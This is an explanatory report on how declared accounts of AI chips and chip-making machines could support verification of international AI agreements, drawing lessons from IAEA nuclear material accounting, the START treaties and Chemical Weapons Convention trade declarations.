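# Accounts of AI chips and chip-making machines as a basis for verifying AI agreements

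## What the accounts would record and why verification would start with them

Accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) chips and chip-making machines are records that would let the parties to an AI agreement check how much computing power each of them holds. AI chips are high-end processors specialised for AI work, normally run by the thousand in data centres, and chip-making machines are the factory equipment used to manufacture them. Each party would list its chips and machines in a formal report, called a declaration. An inspectorate, which could be an international body or the officials of another state, would check it. No regime of this kind exists, and the researchers who have sketched one borrow heavily from nuclear arms control.

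Inspectors would need a way to tell whether any party has a large stock of AI chips it has not reported. If a government declared 200,000 chips and inspectors found all of them, it could still have another 200,000 in a building they had never visited, and they could not search a whole country. But every chip is made in a factory, using machines that very few companies can build. Inspectors could therefore start with production, record what each factory makes, follow the chips to wherever they go, and compare the records with what they find there.

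### From lithography machine to disposal

Chip production depends on lithography scanners, machines that use light to print circuit patterns on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it depends on mirrors from a single German optics firm, Zeiss. These details come from *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint in which members of an interdisciplinary research group argue that a global pause in training the most advanced models is feasible. The article adds that one such scanner travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, which makes a secret delivery difficult.

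The scanner goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, noted that four prominent manufacturers (TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC) each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs, and judged that relatively few fabs were at or near the cutting edge. The manufacturer cuts each finished wafer into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon, and discards those that do not work. A packaging plant then joins one or more good dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. AI chips can be counted only from this stage on, so accounts of earlier stages have to count wafers and dies instead.

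Server makers build the packaged chips into servers, data-centre operators install the servers, and eventually someone scraps them. The number of sites grows along the chain. Estimates that Baker collected in 2023 ranged from 100 to 1,000 large data centres, and one market analyst estimated that the number had doubled in five years, though Baker presumed that significantly fewer held cutting-edge AI chips. A chip that leaves a fab or packaging plant unrecorded could end up in any of a great many buildings, which is a good reason to start the records earlier in the chain, where there are few places to watch.

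### What a party would have to report

In an appendix, Baker sets out what a treaty might require. Parties would report every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory to an international organisation, giving its location, technical specifications and unique identifier. They would report the machines that make such chips in the same way and keep all of this information up to date. They would also have to ensure that the chips keep certain built-in features, including the identifier. They could keep data-centre-quality chips only in production facilities, data centres, storage sites and facilities that destroy chips, or in transit between these places for a limited time.

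Under the restriction on where AI chips could be kept, a few hundred chips in an office basement would be a violation because of their location alone, so inspectors would not have to prove what anyone had been doing with them.

Baker presents all this as a hypothetical, "not a policy suggestion", meant to show that inspectors could verify chip accounts mainly with methods that have close precedents in nuclear arms control. Baker writes that the accounts would help verify an AI agreement but would not be sufficient.

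Baker's reason for reporting machines as well as chips is that a hidden stock of chips can build up only through secret production or through diversion, the secret removal of chips from declared locations. Secret production is impossible if the parties have truthfully reported every site that has chip-making machines, every machine at those sites, and how many chips the machines produce. Inspectors can look for diversion by checking whether the chips on record are still at their recorded locations.

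The argument covers only chips made after the records begin. Chips that a party already owned by then need separate treatment, as do secret factories and countries that never joined.

### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing reportable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, treats checking correctness and checking completeness as separate tasks, a distinction it learned from past failures. Baker recounts that an IAEA system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

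Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took the IAEA's distinction as the starting point for a framework of their own. In it, the organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing declare both what they own and what they do with it. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described. A model really did come from the training its developer reported, for instance.
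- The declared work complies with the rules.
- Nobody made large, unreported use of the declared chips.
- Nobody has a large, unreported collection of chips, whether inside a known data centre or somewhere else.

Accounts of chips and machines mainly serve the last of these, ruling out hidden chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat would pick whichever of the four the inspectors check least well, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Even flawless monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if a party could fill another building with chips without declaring it.

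Checks on how chips are used also depend on the accounts. To check for unreported use of declared chips, inspectors can compare the work a party reports with the work its chips could have done in the same period, which requires knowing how many chips there are and how fast they run. The accounts prove rather little by themselves, but verification would probably have to start with them.

The count does not have to be perfect. Baker and colleagues focus on the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months, and they suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. Researchers writing in Mint similarly estimate that training a model significantly beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. With a threshold that high, a few hundred missing chips would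 matter little on their own. But small evasions can add up, since a party might combine a modest hidden cluster with some unreported use of its declared chips. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that would count as a violation overall.

### Which rules rest on the accounts

How much verification relies on the accounts depends on the rule. Verifying a cap on the number of chips a party may own, or on their combined computing power, relies almost wholly on them, because what the owners do with the chips is irrelevant. Baker and colleagues note that an inspectorate could verify such a cap by asking for declarations of ownership and then checking that there are no large undeclared clusters.

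Much the same is true of a rule about which chips factories may make. The researchers in Mint propose to halt production of chips that can train frontier models, while allowing chips that can only run approved models, and to phase out the older stock. Inspectors would need records of production, withdrawal and destruction, and a way to tell permitted chips from forbidden ones, which is one reason for declarations to include technical specifications. If the permitted chips cannot in practice train new frontier models, inspectors have much less need to monitor what people run on them.

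Counting chips is not enough to verify a limit on training runs, because the same 100,000 chips can answer customers' questions one month and train a new model the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of verification mechanisms therefore separates the goal of finding the chips from that of verifying that they are not doing large-scale training. For the second goal, it lists methods such as requiring data centres to log their chips' activity, re-running a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and classifying work by its power draw and network traffic. All of these are harder than counting, and several need more research before they would work against a state determined to cheat.

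For a rule that covers only the development of models, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could reduce their work by verifying how much computing went to development and how much to other purposes, then examining only the development share in detail. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies, which would regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Lifland also observes that a company could get around nearly any restriction on AI research by doing the prohibited work on computing that nobody effectively monitors. Inspectors would therefore still need the accounts, because an audited statement that a company devotes 20 per cent of its chips to research is of little use until someone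 has established how many chips the company has.

The accounts hardly matter for some rules. If a rule requires a company to run the model it claims to be running, rather than a cheaper one, inspectors only have to check the declared work, and a hidden cluster elsewhere would not affect the result of that check.

### Why chips and not data, algorithms or staff

Developers need other resources besides chips, and an agreement could in principle track one of those instead. Baker and colleagues compare the candidates on two properties that make verification less intrusive. Inspectors can track a resource without prying into unrelated business if it is used almost only for large-scale AI, and a resource is harder to hide if it takes up a lot of physical space.

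| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water for cooling | No | Varies |

*Comparison by Baker and colleagues.*

Chips are the only entry that does well on both counts. Data and algorithms are also hard to account for because anyone can copy them. A stock account balances only because an item that moves to one place is no longer in another, whereas a copied file is in both. Staff cannot be copied, but they change jobs, and newcomers can acquire the same expertise. A register of people would also be far more objectionable than a register of chips. Electricity use helps to identify large sites but is less useful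 for determining what happens inside them.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach the same conclusion for slightly different reasons in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Chips are physical, so states can place verifiable controls on them more easily than on data or algorithms. Developers also cannot train or run AI without hardware, and specialised hardware far outperforms the alternatives, so Harack and colleagues expect control of chips to stay relevant regardless of how the costs of other inputs change.

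The serious difficulty with this case is that the number of chips needed for a given result changes. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Chip accounts still work fairly well when chips are dispersed, because a chip in a small building is recorded like any other. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because many data centres do no AI training and partly because the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

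Better algorithms are a harder problem because, as they improve, a violation takes fewer chips and inspectors must lower the threshold for what they track. The threshold cannot drop far before it covers ordinary consumer goods. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors match the computing power of 33 of Nvidia's H100s, an AI chip of the same period. They doubt that verification could prevent a given level of AI capability indefinitely. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced systems, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

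### Why a detailed list is better than a total

A party could meet a reporting duty by stating the total number of chips at each site or by listing every chip with its identifier. Baker and colleagues say that listing individual chips is not strictly necessary but makes verification easier.

Suppose a data centre reports 100,000 chips but has secretly sent 10,000 of them elsewhere. If it reported only the total, inspectors would have to count or estimate all the chips in the building, and the operator could borrow chips from another site for the day of the visit. With a list of chip identifiers, inspectors can use the method Baker describes, which is to pick a random sample from the list and ask the operator to produce those chips. Borrowed chips would have the wrong identifiers. Each chip the inspectors pick has a one-in-ten chance of being missing, so a sample of 44 would include at least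 one missing chip about 99 per cent of the time. The operator would then have to explain why a specific chip is missing, which is harder than explaining a discrepancy between two large numbers.

Sampling from the list tests whether its entries are correct, but it cannot reveal chips that the party left off. Identifiers also help inspectors detect these omissions, though less decisively. If the accounts record only totals, a party can conceal a batch of chips by lowering a few figures and blaming the difference on manufacturing losses. If the accounts list each chip's identifier, the party has to remove the same identifiers from the records of the manufacturer, the shipper, the server maker and the data centre, some of which are separate companies in other countries. Inspectors gain a lead if the party overlooks one entry, or if they find a single chip anywhere whose identifier is not on the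 list.

The drawback is that a full list exposes where a party keeps its computing power and how much it has. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No official step reported by late November 2026 appears to include shared accounts of chips. In September US President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping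 human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, the leaders reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. Washington's chip measures are unilateral export controls. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, relaying TechCrunch, describes a planned licensing rule for foreign data centres that could rent companies from China and other restricted countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Such licences would give one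 government records of some exports, but no Chinese declaration to check them against. Ten states, China not among them, signed a declaration on supply-chain security the same month; UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security* mentions working groups but no inventory. On 24 November Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would require further research and testing.

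## How nuclear, chemical and missile treaties keep and reconcile accounts

The closest existing model for chip accounts is the IAEA's system for nuclear material. A nuclear plant's operator records what it started with, what arrived and what left, then measures what is there and reports any difference from the records. Missile treaties use simpler accounts, because missiles are large and can carry serial numbers. The treaty that bans chemical weapons relies on the exporting and importing countries to report the same trade separately. The three systems have not worked equally well, and much of the difference depends on whether the items can be counted one by one.

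### How the IAEA balances its accounts

A state that signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA promises to keep its nuclear material out of weapons and to account for all of it. Plant operators keep the records, the state forwards their reports, and IAEA inspectors check them. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes the following steps:

1. The state and the IAEA divide nuclear sites into accounting areas, which the IAEA calls "material balance areas". The operator must be able to measure everything that crosses an area's boundary, and everything inside it when the time comes for a count. Most facilities form a single area, but a large reprocessing plant may need several. Operators do not report movements within an area.
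2. They agree on measurement points, which are places where the material takes a form that someone can measure. These usually include the entrances, exits and stores of an area.
3. The state declares all the material it holds, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. This is the opening balance.
4. The operator reports every change in each area's stock. Shipments and receipts are the obvious changes, but it also has to report material that goes to waste, material lost in processing, and plutonium that forms inside a reactor.
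5. On an agreed date, the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring everything in the area and listing it batch by batch.
6. The state sends the IAEA a balance report, which sets the records against the inventory.

The balance report rests on one formula:

**Unaccounted difference = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing physical stock**

The first three terms make up the book stock, the amount that should be present according to the records. Here is an invented year at a plant that handles plutonium:

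| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120.0 |
| Receipts, at the shipper's figure | +45.0 |
| Correction after the plant measured the receipts itself | −0.2 |
| Shipments | −52.0 |
| Transfers to waste | −1.5 |
| Radioactive decay | −0.5 |
| **Book stock** | **110.8** |
| Closing physical stock | 110.1 |
| **Unaccounted difference** | **0.7** |

The plant has 0.7 kg less than it should. The IAEA treats such a gap as an estimate of how much someone might have been able to divert, not as a sign of diversion in itself. The difference is negative if the measured amount is more than the records imply.

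The correction of 0.2 kg is a shipper–receiver difference, the gap between the 45.0 kg the sender reported and the 44.8 kg the plant measured. IAEA rules require the plant to enter the sender's figure first and then report the discrepancy as a separate change. If the plant simply entered its own 44.8 kg, both sets of books would balance and neither would show the 0.2 kg as a loss.

### Why the difference is rarely zero

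The IAEA distinguishes between items and bulk material. Sealed fuel assemblies are items, because each is an identifiable unit. Liquids, gases and powders are bulk material. Fuel pellets are also bulk material, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, if there are many of them and nobody identifies each one for the accounts. Pellets are solid objects that a person could count, so whether something is bulk material depends partly on how people choose to keep the accounts.

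At a plant that handles only items, the unaccounted difference should normally be zero. At a bulk plant it almost never is, because every weighing and chemical analysis has error, and some material ends up in waste or sticks to equipment. CNIC's *Data*, a compilation of Japan's plutonium stocks as of 2004 by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, illustrates an ordinary year's entries. At one facility, 5.9 kg went into retained waste, 4.3 kg came back out of it, 1.6 kg decayed, and 1.0 kg was unaccounted for.

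Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to investigate. They can start by combining the errors of all the measurements behind the balance, which gives a standard deviation for the difference. Suppose that in the invented plant it is 0.5 kg. If nothing is missing and the measurements have no consistent bias, random error will push the difference above 0.82 kg (1.645 standard deviations) about one time in 20. An inspectorate that accepts that many false alarms would set its threshold at 0.82 kg and would not investigate the 0.7 kg gap.

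But a theft of exactly 0.82 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, since random error is as likely to make the measured loss too small as too large. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be about twice the threshold, or 1.6 kg. More precise measurement would lower both figures. Lowering the threshold without improving the measurements would cause more false alarms.

### How much to detect, and how fast

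The IAEA calls the amount it wants to detect a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb. It sets this at 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it is usable in a weapon.

The IAEA wants to be able to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more from a facility over the accounting period. Whether the accounts alone can support that conclusion depends on the size of the plant. Suppose the standard deviation of a yearly balance is 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through. At a plant handling 275 kg a year, inspectors could then reliably detect losses of about 9 kg or more from the accounts, which is close to one significant quantity. At a plant ten times larger, with equally good instruments,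 they could reliably detect only losses of about 90 kg or more, or 11 significant quantities. Enough plutonium for a bomb could therefore go missing from a large plant without the accounts reliably showing it. Partly for this reason, inspectors also use seals and cameras, which the IAEA describes as important complements to the accounts.

A yearly balance could also reveal a theft many months after it happened. The IAEA therefore has a timeliness goal as well, which is to detect the abrupt diversion of a significant quantity soon enough for others to respond. The required speed depends on how long a state would need to turn the stolen material into metal parts for a bomb:

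| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

*Estimates by the IAEA.*

These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and assembled every other part of the bomb. They exclude the time for transport and final assembly. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA may accept slower detection in a state that it has concluded has no undeclared nuclear activities. That seems reasonable, since such a state would probably still have to build the plants.

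### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that a reprocessing plant at Tokai, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to recover plutonium, had come up 206 kg short since it began operating. The plant had extracted about 6.9 tonnes over that period. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that officials denied any illicit removal. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described the shortfall as enough for 25 nuclear bombs.

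The 206 kg was a shipper–receiver difference that accumulated between 1977 and September 2002. A 2003 status report by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, explained how it arose. The power stations that sent the fuel had used computer codes to calculate how much plutonium their reactors should have produced, and had never measured it. Tokai could measure the plutonium only after chopping up the fuel and dissolving it, so the government was comparing the stations' calculations with Tokai's measurements.

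By April, Japanese officials, the plant's operator and the IAEA had traced most of the gap:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Original cumulative difference | 206 |
| Flowed into liquid waste without passing the measuring tank | −106 |
| Decayed between shipment and measurement | −29 |
| Stuck to discarded fuel cladding | −12 |
| **Revised cumulative difference** | **59** |

*Figures from MEXT.*

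More than half of the original gap came from a single flow that bypassed the measurement point. When workers washed the filters used on the dissolved fuel, some plutonium went with the residue straight into the waste tanks. The operator found this plutonium by analysing the tanks and the waste it had already turned into glass. It measured the plutonium on the cladding with a neutron detector developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The decay was predictable, but nobody had assessed the losses from before 1994.

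The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9 per cent of all the plutonium processed. MEXT considered this reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. Still, 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and the accounts alone could not rule out that someone had taken some of it. The IAEA's confidence also rested on inspections, cameras and seals, and checks on the plant's design.

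Spread evenly over 25 years, the original gap was about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year. There is no evidence of theft, but the same bad measurements could have hidden the theft of plutonium at that rate. The ministry conceded that the corrections had taken too long. The IAEA had inspected Tokai since 1977, but according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, it did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996.

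Tokai was a declared plant that inspectors could visit, but Iraq ran a secret programme outside the accounts. The IAEA later gained wider powers under an agreement called the Additional Protocol. Even for 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 92 states, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared.

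### Numbered missiles

Accounts are much easier to keep when they cover a limited number of large objects. The United States signed START I with the Soviet Union in 1991 and New START with Russia in 2010. Both treaties limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. As Baker describes, each side reported the number, types and locations of its weapons covered by the treaty. The other side checked these reports with satellites and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurements. START I also allowed permanent monitoring at the gates of certain missile factories.

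The two sides exchanged complete data when each treaty began, updated the data every six months, and notified each other of individual changes in between, such as when a missile was moved or destroyed. New START required a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, for every long-range missile and heavy bomber. START I had required identifiers only for missiles designed for mobile launchers, which are harder to keep track of than missiles in fixed silos.

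The IAEA's formula works for missiles too, but the unaccounted difference should be exactly zero. If the records for a base list 40 missiles and inspectors can find only 39, measurement error cannot explain the missing one. If each missile has an identifier, inspectors can also check whether the owner sent a notice that the missing missile had moved.

The verification systems for these treaties had no known major failures, according to Baker, though they faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging but fairly thin evidence. Satellites also helped inspectors a great deal, because silos and bomber bases are visible from above. If one side had left a whole base off its list, the other would have had a reasonable chance of spotting it. Some earlier treaties, including the SALT I agreements of 1972, relied on satellites and other national intelligence without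 any inspections.

Lists like these also go out of date quickly. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped providing the half-yearly data. This left the United States with an old list of Russian missiles and no right to be told when one moved.

### When two countries report the same trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers thousands of industrial sites, because many chemicals that could go into weapons also have ordinary uses. It sorts the most important ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous chemicals, which have few peaceful uses. Companies trade Schedule 2 and especially Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. Each year, member states report how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they exported and imported, broken down by country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention,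 compares the exporter's figures with the importer's.

They usually disagree. OPCW (2025) gave figures for trade in 2023, and the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) collected similar ones for 2019:

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers that states declared | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the reporting threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Of these, transfers with mismatched figures | 581 (71%) | 567 (70%) |
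| States involved in a mismatch | 92 | 89 |

*Figures from OPCW and the Stimson Center; percentages calculated from them.*

These mismatches are too large to be rounding errors, because a transfer counts as mismatched only if the two countries' declared amounts differ by more than a threshold, including when one country declares nothing. The threshold is 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals and ranges from 1 kg to 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals.

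When the OPCW reviewed the explanations that countries gave for mismatches in 2015, it found that the most common causes were differences in national rules and in how governments collected their data, according to its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017). The United Kingdom, for example, has no minimum threshold for declaring these chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), so it might declare a trade that its partner does not have to declare.

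Two countries' figures can differ even when they use the same threshold. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives an example in which both countries wrongly apply the one-tonne limit to each company instead of to the national total. Each country then leaves out companies that traded less than the limit. The two totals omit different sales, because an importer above the limit may have bought from several exporters below it. In the example, the exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing country declares 2.6.

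Other causes in the OPCW's guidance are more mundane:

- Someone enters litres instead of kilograms, or reads "1,500" as one and a half tonnes when the writer meant one thousand five hundred.
- A company or official mistakes one chemical for another, which can create several mismatches at once.
- A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two countries report it in different years.
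- The exporter names a country that the goods merely passed through, or the goods enter a free port without the knowledge of the government responsible for it.

Sometimes both countries check their records and stand by their figures. The OPCW's reply form has an option for this case, "not identified", and the mismatch remains recorded without an explanation.

In 2008, according to the WTO, member states agreed on what "import" and "export" mean in these declarations. In 2017 customs authorities introduced separate codes for the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals, several of which had previously shared a code with one another. The share of mismatches was nevertheless 71 per cent for 2019 and 70 per cent for 2023. Not every country adopted the new codes at once, and the figures might have been worse without them, but the clearer definitions and codes have clearly not solved the problem.

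Most mismatches are probably innocent. But when seven in ten large transfers fail to match, a deliberate omission looks much like a clerical error, and officials have hundreds of cases to investigate every year.

The convention's own records suggest that two countries' accounts can match much more closely when transfers are few and countries give notice of each one, as they do for Schedule 1 chemicals, instead of only reporting yearly totals. For 2023, states declared 29 transfers of these chemicals, and in 28 cases both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer.

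China and Japan also separately declare the chemical munitions that Japan abandoned on Chinese territory. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had received declarations of 153,677 items from China and 153,665 from Japan, a difference of 12. The two governments work closely to excavate and destroy these weapons, so their figures are not wholly independent. But because they are counting physical objects, they can settle a disagreement by examining the munitions.

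### What carries over to chips

Finished AI chips and chip-making machines can be accounted for like missiles. They are solid objects that can each have an identifier, so the unaccounted difference should in principle be zero, and an operator cannot attribute a missing server to measurement error. The main complication is volume, since a list of AI chips could run to millions of entries, and some would be wrong even if everybody were honest. If chip accounts disagreed at the same rate as the Chinese and Japanese munitions counts, a million chips would produce about 80 discrepancies. Inspectors could pursue 80 cases one by one but not 100,000, so an early task for any chip regime would be to find out how often honest accounts contain errors.

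Chips still being made inside a fab are more like bulk material. Wafers are easy to count, but nobody can know in advance how many of the dies on each one will work. Dies therefore resemble fuel pellets, which are separate objects but which IAEA accounting treats as bulk material when they are not individually identified. If a fab makes 10,000 wafers with 60 large dies each, and reports that 70 per cent of the dies work when the true figure is 75 per cent, it has 30,000 unreported working dies. Uncertainty about yield can hide these dies, much as uncertainty in weighing can hide missing nuclear material.

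Tokai's largest error came from a waste stream that nobody had measured properly. A fab could create the same problem by calculating its scrap as the number of dies it started with minus the number it shipped. The books would then always balance, because any stolen dies would be counted as scrap. Inspectors would need a separate count of the rejects.

For chips moving between companies and countries, the chemical declarations are the more useful warning. Yearly national totals would be a poor way to track AI chips, which may pass through several countries between the packaging plant and the data centre. The records are more likely to match if both parties report each shipment individually, by identifier, using the same definitions of a chip and a transfer. The IAEA's rule on shipper–receiver differences would also work well. A server maker that expected 10,000 chips and received 9,990 would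 enter 10,000 and then report ten missing, so the shortfall would be visible and someone would have to explain it.

The parties would have to choose their own equivalents of the significant quantity and the timeliness goal. The quantity would probably be a number of chips or an amount of computing power, and unlike 8 kg of plutonium, it would have to fall as algorithms improved. The timeliness goal may be a little easier, because a large training run takes months, and inspectors who discovered that chips were missing within a few weeks might still be in time to stop it. However, the equivalent of conversion time could be very short, because chips need no chemical conversion and a party that had prepared a hidden data centre could use them as soon as it installed them.

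Wrong records are harder to correct for chips than for plutonium. At Tokai, investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened over 25 years because plutonium emits radiation, decays at a known rate and was still in the waste tanks. Chips emit no radiation, and they leave no residue in an empty server hall that inspectors could swab to find out how many it once held. Satellites can't count chips through a roof as they can count missile silos. If 10,000 chips left a warehouse three years ago and nobody recorded it, inspectors would have to find the chips or someone who remembers where they went.

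## What would be declared, by whom and how often

Chip accounts could follow the IAEA's division of labour between companies, governments and inspectors. Negotiators would still have to decide which companies report, what they record about each chip or machine, and how soon they report a change. The hardest choice would probably be how powerful a chip must be before it counts.

### Which sites would report

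Under Baker's hypothetical scheme, four groups of sites would submit accounts. Equipment suppliers and their warehouses would report chip-making machines. Fabs would report their machines and the AI chips they make. Data centres and chip storage sites would report only chips. Disposal sites would report both, because a party could falsely claim to have melted down 5,000 chips or scrapped a chip-making machine and keep using them.

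This list passes over most of the companies that handle a chip between the fab and the data centre. MIRI's draft treaty covers more of them. Its latest version, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs. The coalition's technical body would monitor chip production from fabrication onwards, including memory, testing, packaging and assembly. A fuller list of reporting sites might look like this:

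| Site | Chips and parts to report | Machines to report |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment suppliers and warehouses | None | Built, stored and shipped |
| Fabs | Wafers, working dies, rejects, shipments | Installed and stored |
| Memory makers | HBM stacks made and shipped | Installed and stored |
| Packaging and test plants | Dies and HBM received, AI chips finished, rejects | Installed and stored |
| Server makers | AI chips received, servers shipped | None |
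| Repairers | AI chips received, returned and replaced | None |
| Data centres and chip stores | Every AI chip held | None |
| Disposal sites | Received and destroyed | Received and destroyed |

*Baker lists equipment suppliers, fabs, data centres, chip stores and disposal sites. The other rows fill the gaps between them.*

Memory makers are worth including, even though they never handle a processor, because their sales can be checked against the number of chips a packaging plant reports making. Suppose a plant buys 600,000 HBM stacks and each AI chip needs six. If it reports making 80,000 chips, it has used 480,000 stacks and has to explain what happened to the other 120,000. Repairers are worth including because replacing a faulty chip makes one identifier on the data centre's list wrong without changing the number of chips there.

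Baker does not ask carriers for accounts, though cameras and GPS devices on their vehicles would help inspectors follow the chips. Someone still has to be responsible for a shipment in transit, and it would be simplest for the sender to keep it in its accounts until the receiver confirms its arrival.

### What a record would contain

To the location, specifications and identifier that Baker asks for, the register in MIRI's draft adds the interconnects, the links that let chips work together. Inspectors would need a few more details to trace an item that had gone missing:

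| Field | AI chip | Chip-making machine |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number of the finished package | Manufacturer's serial number |
| Model | Designer, product name and version | Manufacturer, product name and upgrades |
| Performance | Computing speed, memory and links | Production step and wafers per hour |
| Owner | Company with legal title | Company with legal title |
| Holder | Company in physical possession | Company in physical possession |
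| Location | Site, room and server | Site and production line |
| Status | In stock, in transit, installed, under repair, broken or destroyed | In stock, in transit, working, idle, dismantled or destroyed |
| Date | When someone last confirmed the entry | When someone last confirmed the entry |
| Last movement | Origin, destination, date and notice number | Origin, destination, date and notice number |

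The owner and the holder are often different companies. A leasing firm in one country may own chips that a data-centre operator holds in another. If the record named only one company, both countries might declare the same chips, or neither might. Baker's rule that a party reports the chips on its own territory would settle which country declares them, and recording both names would let inspectors check with either company.

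MIRI's register requires serial numbers only "where available". This exception is understandable for old stock, but it undermines random sampling from the list, because an operator that has declared "2,000 chips, numbers unknown" can show inspectors any 2,000 chips.

A data centre could also abuse the status field by marking 3,000 working chips as broken, removing them from its accounts and sending them to a hidden site. Under MIRI's draft, broken and surplus chips therefore count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without permission.

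Some rules would also require declaring the customer who uses the chip. Under US export rules that took effect in November 2026, a data centre abroad may need a licence if it begins renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this can apply to chips that are already installed and never move. A register of owners, holders and locations would not show such a rental. It would be enough for a cap on the chips in each country, but not for an agreement that counted rented computing power against the renter's country.

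### Stock reports and transfer reports

A party could report its whole stock at fixed intervals or report each transfer as it happens. Stock reports alone don't show what happens between reporting dates. Suppose a data centre declares 50,000 chips on 1 January and the same 50,000 on 31 March. It could have lent 8,000 of them to a secret project for ten weeks in between, and both reports would still be true.

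Transfer reports would cover those ten weeks, or at least force the operator to break the rules by leaving something out. But errors in them accumulate. If a clerk fails to record one delivery, the register stays wrong until somebody checks it against what is in the building. With both kinds of report, inspectors can balance the accounts from one stock report to the next, as the IAEA does.

MIRI's draft requires both, as New START did. Each party would submit its first register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, within a country or across a border. The technical body would have to approve each transfer in advance, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, a party could move chips first and notify the technical body as soon as practicable.

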